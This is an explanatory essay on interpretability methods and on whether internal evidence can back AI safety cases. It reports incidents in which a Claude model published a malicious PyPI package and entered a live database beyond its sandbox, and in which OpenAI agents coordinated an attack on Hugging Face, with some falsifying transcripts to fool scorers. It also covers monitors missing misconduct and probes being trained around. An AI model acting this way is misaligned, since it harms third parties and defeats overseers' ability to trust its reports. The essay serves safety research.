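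- L_frequency penalises subcomponents that many tokens need, which discourages merging unrelated functions into one part.
- L_remainder measures the part of the original weights that the subcomponents leave out.

The first two terms matter because parts can cancel each other out. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A method that only removed all the apparently unnecessary parts together would miss both.

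Earlier versions of VPD worked on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, these versions recovered even mechanisms that were spread across neurons or layers, or that operated on concepts in superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes VPD's immediate predecessor, which used random factors but not adversarial ones.

The researchers used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average, or 2.1%. Most of the subcomponents they examined were active on recognisable kinds of text. The method also split attention into meaningful parts, including one that responds to "it" followed by a form of "to be". In a first test of editing, the researchers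 changed how the model predicts emotions by manually altering its weights.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the necessary subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The gap is larger when the factors are chosen adversarially. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so removing supposedly unnecessary parts can destroy the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but they don't consider the decomposition robust at 160 steps.

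In a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Later results are less encouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. A language model saw four texts that activated one subcomponent and one text that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With VPD, the model succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2, 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen, compared with 68%, 62% and 57% with the researchers' own method, ASPD. Testing VPD on single matrices may put it at a disadvantage, since Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose a whole network at once.

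ASPD learns features of the residual stream along with the subcomponents and uses each feature as a switch for one subcomponent. It is trained to reproduce the output of the matrix under study rather than the model's final output, which makes training easier in deep networks. The largest decompositions by late 2026 appear to be those of Cao and colleagues, who decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together into 442,368 subcomponents, but only one matrix of Qwen3-8B.

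VPD trains its parts so that removing any combination of unnecessary ones leaves the output unchanged. Cao and colleagues tested this kind of training, found mixed or negative effects, and left it out of ASPD. This matters for safety because ASPD's parts may cancel each other out in ways that nobody has checked. They did test edits that removed subcomponents linked to a chosen feature. On Qwen3-8B, these edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random subcomponents, though most of the change still fell on other features.

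Both methods need activations as well as weights, because they identify the necessary parts from the activations that ordinary text produces. If the fourth neuron of the sabotaged sensor network never fired during this process, its weights would look unnecessary or end up in the remainder. A decomposition can explain how a known behaviour works, but it cannot rule out a trigger that was missing from its training data.

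### Training with most weights at zero

Developers could also train models to be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually increased the share of zeros until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Choosing which weights to remove by size works here because the remaining weights can adapt after each removal.

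Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do each one. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

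One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening mark. One fires on either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

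Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, which determines whether the model writes one or two closing brackets. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to leave out the second bracket. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had used an explanation based on weights to find a failure on inputs that nobody had yet tried, which is what a safety analysis needs.

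The explanation still started from a task the researchers had chosen. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. They explained only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have individual explanations, a far larger share than in an ordinary model with 70 million parameters.

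Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models balance ability and readability better, but it is still difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A possible compromise is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change back to the dense model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. The researchers suggest building such a sparse counterpart only for a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception.

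### A limit from cryptography

Better tools may not be enough against a skilled attacker. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of its weights would find. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such behaviours, and it would no longer apply if advances in cryptanalysis broke those assumptions.

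Banerjee and Aarne treat inspecting a finished model as only one of four defences. The others are securing the systems on which developers train and run it, checking where the training data came from, and monitoring the model in use. Securing the systems and checking the data can prevent a backdoor from getting into the weights, and monitoring might catch its effects even if nobody can find it by inspecting the model.

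## Whether internal evidence can support a safety case

These defences against hidden behaviour produce different kinds of evidence, and someone has to judge whether the combined evidence justifies using the model. Engineers call this work safety assurance. It often ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims that tests, proofs or records can support. It does not have to include evidence about a network's internals. Suppose a machine relies on the sensor network to notice a broken sensor. An engineer could add a line of ordinary code that subtracts one reading from the other and overrules the network's "agree" whenever they differ by 0.5 or more. The safety case could then rely on that line, and the faulty weight leading out of h₁ would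 no longer matter. Nobody can write a similar line that recognises every harmful answer from a language model, so developers and regulators are interested in evidence from inside the network.

### Why coverage counts for aircraft software

Most developers of software for civil aircraft follow DO-178C. They write requirements first and record which requirement each piece of code implements. They derive their tests from the requirements, and only then measure how much of the code those tests executed. For the most critical software, the measure is MC/DC, the criterion that sign-sign coverage imitates.

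A gap in coverage then probably means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code serves no requirement, in which case the developers have to remove or justify it. Coverage is informative here because the developers have already established what each line is for.

The same discipline would expose the fault in the sensor network. The requirement mentions only the difference between the readings, but h₁ computes their sum, so a reviewer would find no requirement that h₁ implements. In a trained network, however, nobody wrote any of the neurons to implement a requirement, so the reviewer would find none for the useful neurons either and couldn't single out the faulty one. Neuron coverage uses the same kind of measurement as aircraft software testing, but it lacks the record linking each part to a requirement, which is needed to interpret the result.

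Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also point out, in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that engineers understand comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail. Physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these products operate, whereas the inputs to a leading AI model have no such limits.

Guidance for machine learning in vehicles and aircraft relies heavily on evidence other than a network's internals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an approach called learning assurance, which focuses on the data, the training process and how well performance carries over to new inputs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on an aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Developers can trace a requirement to the data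 that represent it and the tests that check it, even when they can't trace it to a weight.

### From internal numbers to a safety claim

An argument that starts from weights or activations and ends with "this system is acceptably safe" needs at least five premises:

1. The numbers record the network's computation exactly.
2. The states that analysts examine include those that the network enters in use.
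3. The quantity they measure tracks the hazard.
4. It still does so after retraining, on new inputs, and when someone is under pressure to pass the check.
5. An independent party can repeat the measurement.

If any of these is false, a reassuring measurement gives the claim little support. An alarming measurement can still be useful, because it may lead investigators to a problem they can confirm in another way.

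The premise about exact records is the easiest to satisfy, apart from rounding and quantization. But an analyst needs the exact input as well as the weights. A token's activations in a transformer can depend on all the text before it, so rerunning a model on an incomplete transcript can produce activations that differ from the original ones. The network may also be only one part of the system that causes harm. Two series of incidents in 2026 tested these premises outside the laboratory.

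### What Anthropic learned from Mythos 5

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's live database.

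Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic suggested that the model had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company later withdrew this claim as too strong, because it had inferred the model's beliefs from the model's statements about them.

For the full inquiry, the researchers read the chain of thought, interrupted the transcript at various points to ask questions, and reran the model from edited versions of the transcript. They also read its activations with natural language autoencoders and with the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. Anthropic's researchers treat agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was present.

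The results show how hard it is to examine the states that matter. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 its tool outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. A short test of whether the model can recognise the real internet would therefore have produced a reassuring result, because the state that led to harm arose only after a long series of actions.

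The effect of a reminder also depended on how recent it was. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to leave alone every system that its task did not name. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when this message came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Activation measurements taken during those tests would not have covered such an exercise either.

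Another experiment bears on whether a measured quantity tracks the hazard. The researchers edited the output just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, to make the environment look more real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

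Suppose an analyst had a probe that perfectly detected whether the model thought its target might be real. If the model's statements matched its internal state, the probe's score would have risen sharply in this experiment while the harmful behaviour continued, so the probe would have been a poor alarm despite its accuracy. Anthropic describes the underlying problem as recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Because recklessness is a pattern over many actions, a reading at a single token may not capture it.

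Activation readings contributed modestly to the conclusions. They "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Anthropic's researchers say they trust the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because they have more experience interpreting these. The stronger evidence for biased reasoning came from comparing and editing transcripts, which requires running the model but not seeing its internals.

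A second inquiry, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for these tests, so the misconfiguration in the earlier incidents can't explain this one.

### An inquiry without the model

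The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to work without the model most involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a software repository, and about 700 joined the attack. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files.

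These records were large but not entirely reliable. Many agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. Some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts. The substitutions were all small-scale tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out more successful tampering. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

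About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR could not query this model, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without access to the model, METR could neither compute its activations nor rerun it from edited transcripts, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's report or OpenAI's.

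Activations might have added little to some parts of this inquiry. METR wanted to find out what the agents did, how they worked together and whether they concealed it. The agents' written reasoning was often frank and included their reasons for joining an attack they recognised as outside their task. They coordinated through messages, so no single agent's activations would contain the whole plan. A separate log of executed commands would also check for falsified transcripts more directly than a probe. Google DeepMind's team had acknowledged in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with agents that reason at length in complex environments.

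Internal evidence would be more useful for the question Anthropic faced with Mythos 5, which was whether the stated reason for an action was the real one. To be able to examine internals later, a developer has to keep the model, the complete inputs and enough of the environment to rerun the events.

Both inquiries relied heavily on AI to read the evidence. METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading. Anthropic used language models to classify Claude's outputs and could not check every result by hand. Analysis of activations still depends on AI when another language model translates them into text.

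Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. In its report, which the article quotes, OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system was not running at the time. The failure to notice the attack is therefore evidence for monitoring written reasoning, but it is little evidence about whether activation monitoring would have done better.

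### Why developers also monitor activations

Monitoring the chain of thought would have worked less well on Mythos 5. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

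Newer models may write out even less of their reasoning. In his December 3, 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

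Anthropic now builds production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the incident inquiry also warns that they tend to invent details. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal use that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these find.

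How much an activation monitor adds to a safety case depends on which failures it catches. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 10 of 100 incidents and an activation monitor misses 30. If their misses are independent, about three incidents escape both. If the activation monitor's 30 misses include the other monitor's ten, all ten escape both and the activation monitor adds nothing. A developer who wants to count the monitors as two layers of protection has to measure this overlap, because it can't be worked out from their separate accuracy figures. The test should preferably use incidents like the one with Mythos 5, where the written reasoning is misleading.

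### Retraining, new prompts and pressure to pass

A check that works on one version of a network can fail on another. The probe for agreement in the sensor network has weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) and a threshold term of −0.25. On the readings (1, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 0, 0) and the probe's score is 0.75, which correctly indicates agreement. If h₁ and h₃ swap places, the network's answers stay the same, but the activations become (0, 0, 1) and the probe's score becomes −0.75, which wrongly indicates disagreement. Retraining from a different random start can produce this kind of change. Fine-tuning usually leaves neurons in their places but can still shift what they respond to, so developers have to retest the probe after each update.

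The behaviour can also change between versions. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic isn't sure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Even so, a safety case for one of these models would be poor evidence that another is safe.

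Internal results can also depend on a prompt's wording. In Yoo's *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), activation patching seemed to show that the small model Gemma 2 2B processes how strongly a rule binds (roughly, "must" or "may") in layers 7 and 8. When Yoo changed the order of the possible answers, layer 10 also passed the test, and when Yoo used a different style of prompt, no layer passed. A safety case that cited only the first result would make this location seem more certain than it is.

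Pressure to pass makes internal evidence less reliable. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The attack required either access to the probe or control over the model's training. Outsiders usually have neither, but the developer has both. If the developer keeps retraining a model until a probe stops flagging bad behaviour, the training may remove the behaviour or only change how the activations represent it. A second probe kept out of training helps distinguish the two, as long as the developer doesn't also keep adjusting the model to that probe.

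### Can an outsider repeat the measurement?

Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge whether the company has interpreted the written reasoning fairly. The activation readings depend less on the model's own account, but outsiders cannot repeat them without the weights and so have to trust Anthropic's report of them.

An outside review doesn't necessarily verify the evidence behind a developer's safety argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. They worked from that report alone, under terms that predate METR's employee-like access, so they could judge whether the argument was sound but couldn't check the measurements behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither,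 and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for more access, so that investigators can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Retraining a model without particular data would help them find causes. For its own incidents, Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. This should make the account of events much easier to check. Repeating the activation readings would also require access to the model's internals and the tools that Anthropic used.

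Even when a measurement is repeatable, an auditor may attach it to the wrong claim. Yoo had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write 600 audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The passages and instructions stayed the same, while the supporting evidence changed. Some reports could cite notes on the passage, others could cite the internals of Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage, and a control group received internals from a different passage without being told. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5:

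| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notes on the passage | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 |
| model internals | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| both | – | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 |

Internal evidence more than doubled the number of citations but made the reports less well grounded. Supplying both the internal evidence and the notes made the reports slightly more useful, but this package contained about seven times as many items as the notes alone. Reports in the control group still cited 9.65 items on average. Thirty-nine of the 60 were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused irrelevant internal evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

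Yoo's task is a hard test for internal evidence, because an auditor can answer the questions by reading the passage. The result shows that a plausible conclusion with many technical citations can rest on unrelated evidence. It doesn't show that internals are useless for finding a hidden objective, and a stronger auditor might notice the mismatch. Reviewers of a safety case could test for unrelated evidence by swapping in measurements from another model or input and checking whether the argument still seems to work.

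### Claims about hidden objectives

Seth and Sankarapu concentrate on claims that something is absent, which are the hardest for a safety case to support. Behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that conceals an objective during every test from one that never had it, because both produce the same record. Seth and Sankarapu accept these tests for more limited claims, such as bounds on demographic bias or the presence of a particular ability.

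The argument that passing tests gives no evidence against a hidden objective is strictly true only if the concealment is perfect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a model with one would pass the tests 60% of the time. If models without one always pass, then a pass lowers the chance to 0.06/0.96, or about 6%. If a model with a hidden objective would also always pass, the chance stays at 10%. Good tests can therefore provide some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well a model could hide one, which nobody knows.

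The same reasoning applies to internal evidence. If a probe catches 95% of models with hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, a clean result would lower the initial 10% probability of a hidden objective to about 0.6%. But researchers can measure the 95% only on models whose objectives they already know, usually because they trained those objectives in. If an objective that arose by itself looks different inside the network, the probe's true detection rate could be far lower.

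Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and concluded that many rely on evidence that outside verifiers can't currently obtain. Their ratings partly reflect their own judgement of what access verifiers should have, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts.

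They don't think interpretability can fill the gap yet. Its methods can be brittle, and researchers have not solved the problem of overlapping concepts in large models. As a positive example, they cite a game in which teams with interpretability tools did better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. Since that team lacked the data, this comparison alone doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

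### A pilot with fixed thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement. A developer would make a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer would have to supply three kinds of internal evidence:

| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum result |
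|---|---|---|
| linear probe | activations predict whether a prompt calls for the behaviour | AUROC of 0.95 on new scenarios involving concealment |
| activation patching | disabling particular components makes the model refuse much less often | an effect of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| comparison before and after training | the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training | any positive difference |

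AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The verifier, or another independent body, would set the minimum results before the evaluation, and the developer could agree to make them stricter but not looser. The verifier would then rerun the developer's published code in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that keeps the weights and training data confidential. A limit on computation, such as one day on a single H100 chip, would stop either side from searching indefinitely for a favourable result. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the results could not be reproduced.

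Fixing the thresholds in advance and publishing failures would both improve on current practice, but the thresholds are less demanding than they look. If the scores of positive and negative examples follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means catching only half of the positive examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The study from which Seth and Sankarapu derive the threshold reported catching 95–99% at that rate. A minimum catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate would be more useful for a safety case than a minimum AUROC. For the comparison before and after training, even a negligible difference would pass.

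The pilot also does not address the problem that motivates it. Seth and Sankarapu require a claim that the verifier can decide on a test set. The claim that a model refuses dangerous requests meets this condition, but the claim that it has no hidden objective does not, because nobody can collect examples of an unidentified objective. A successful pilot would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence for a known behaviour, which is worth establishing, but it would not support claims that a model has no hidden objective.

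Model size is another limit. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible in secure enclaves for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching of models with 405 billion parameters or more is not yet feasible there, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Henry discusses, has 2.8 trillion. Comparing a model before and after training would also require developers to give access to an earlier version, which they may want to keep secret for commercial reasons.

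Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one fragile assurance with another. A probe may give the same result every time without measuring anything that matters to safety, and disabling a component may reduce refusals without revealing how the model decides to refuse. A technical explanation could then make a weak claim look well supported. They answer that no single method would be decisive, and that agreement between three different methods is harder to explain away.

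Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods share a source of error. In the pilot, the developer chooses the examples for the probe, the components to disable and the code that the verifier reruns. A mistake in the developer's definition of the behaviour could affect all three results, and the verifier would reproduce it. The verifier's control of the test set is a partial safeguard. Letting the verifier design at least one of the three analyses independently would be a stronger safeguard but would need more access and computation than the proposal allows. If the pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to narrow the claims that developers have to substantiate rather than standardise a weaker form of evidence.
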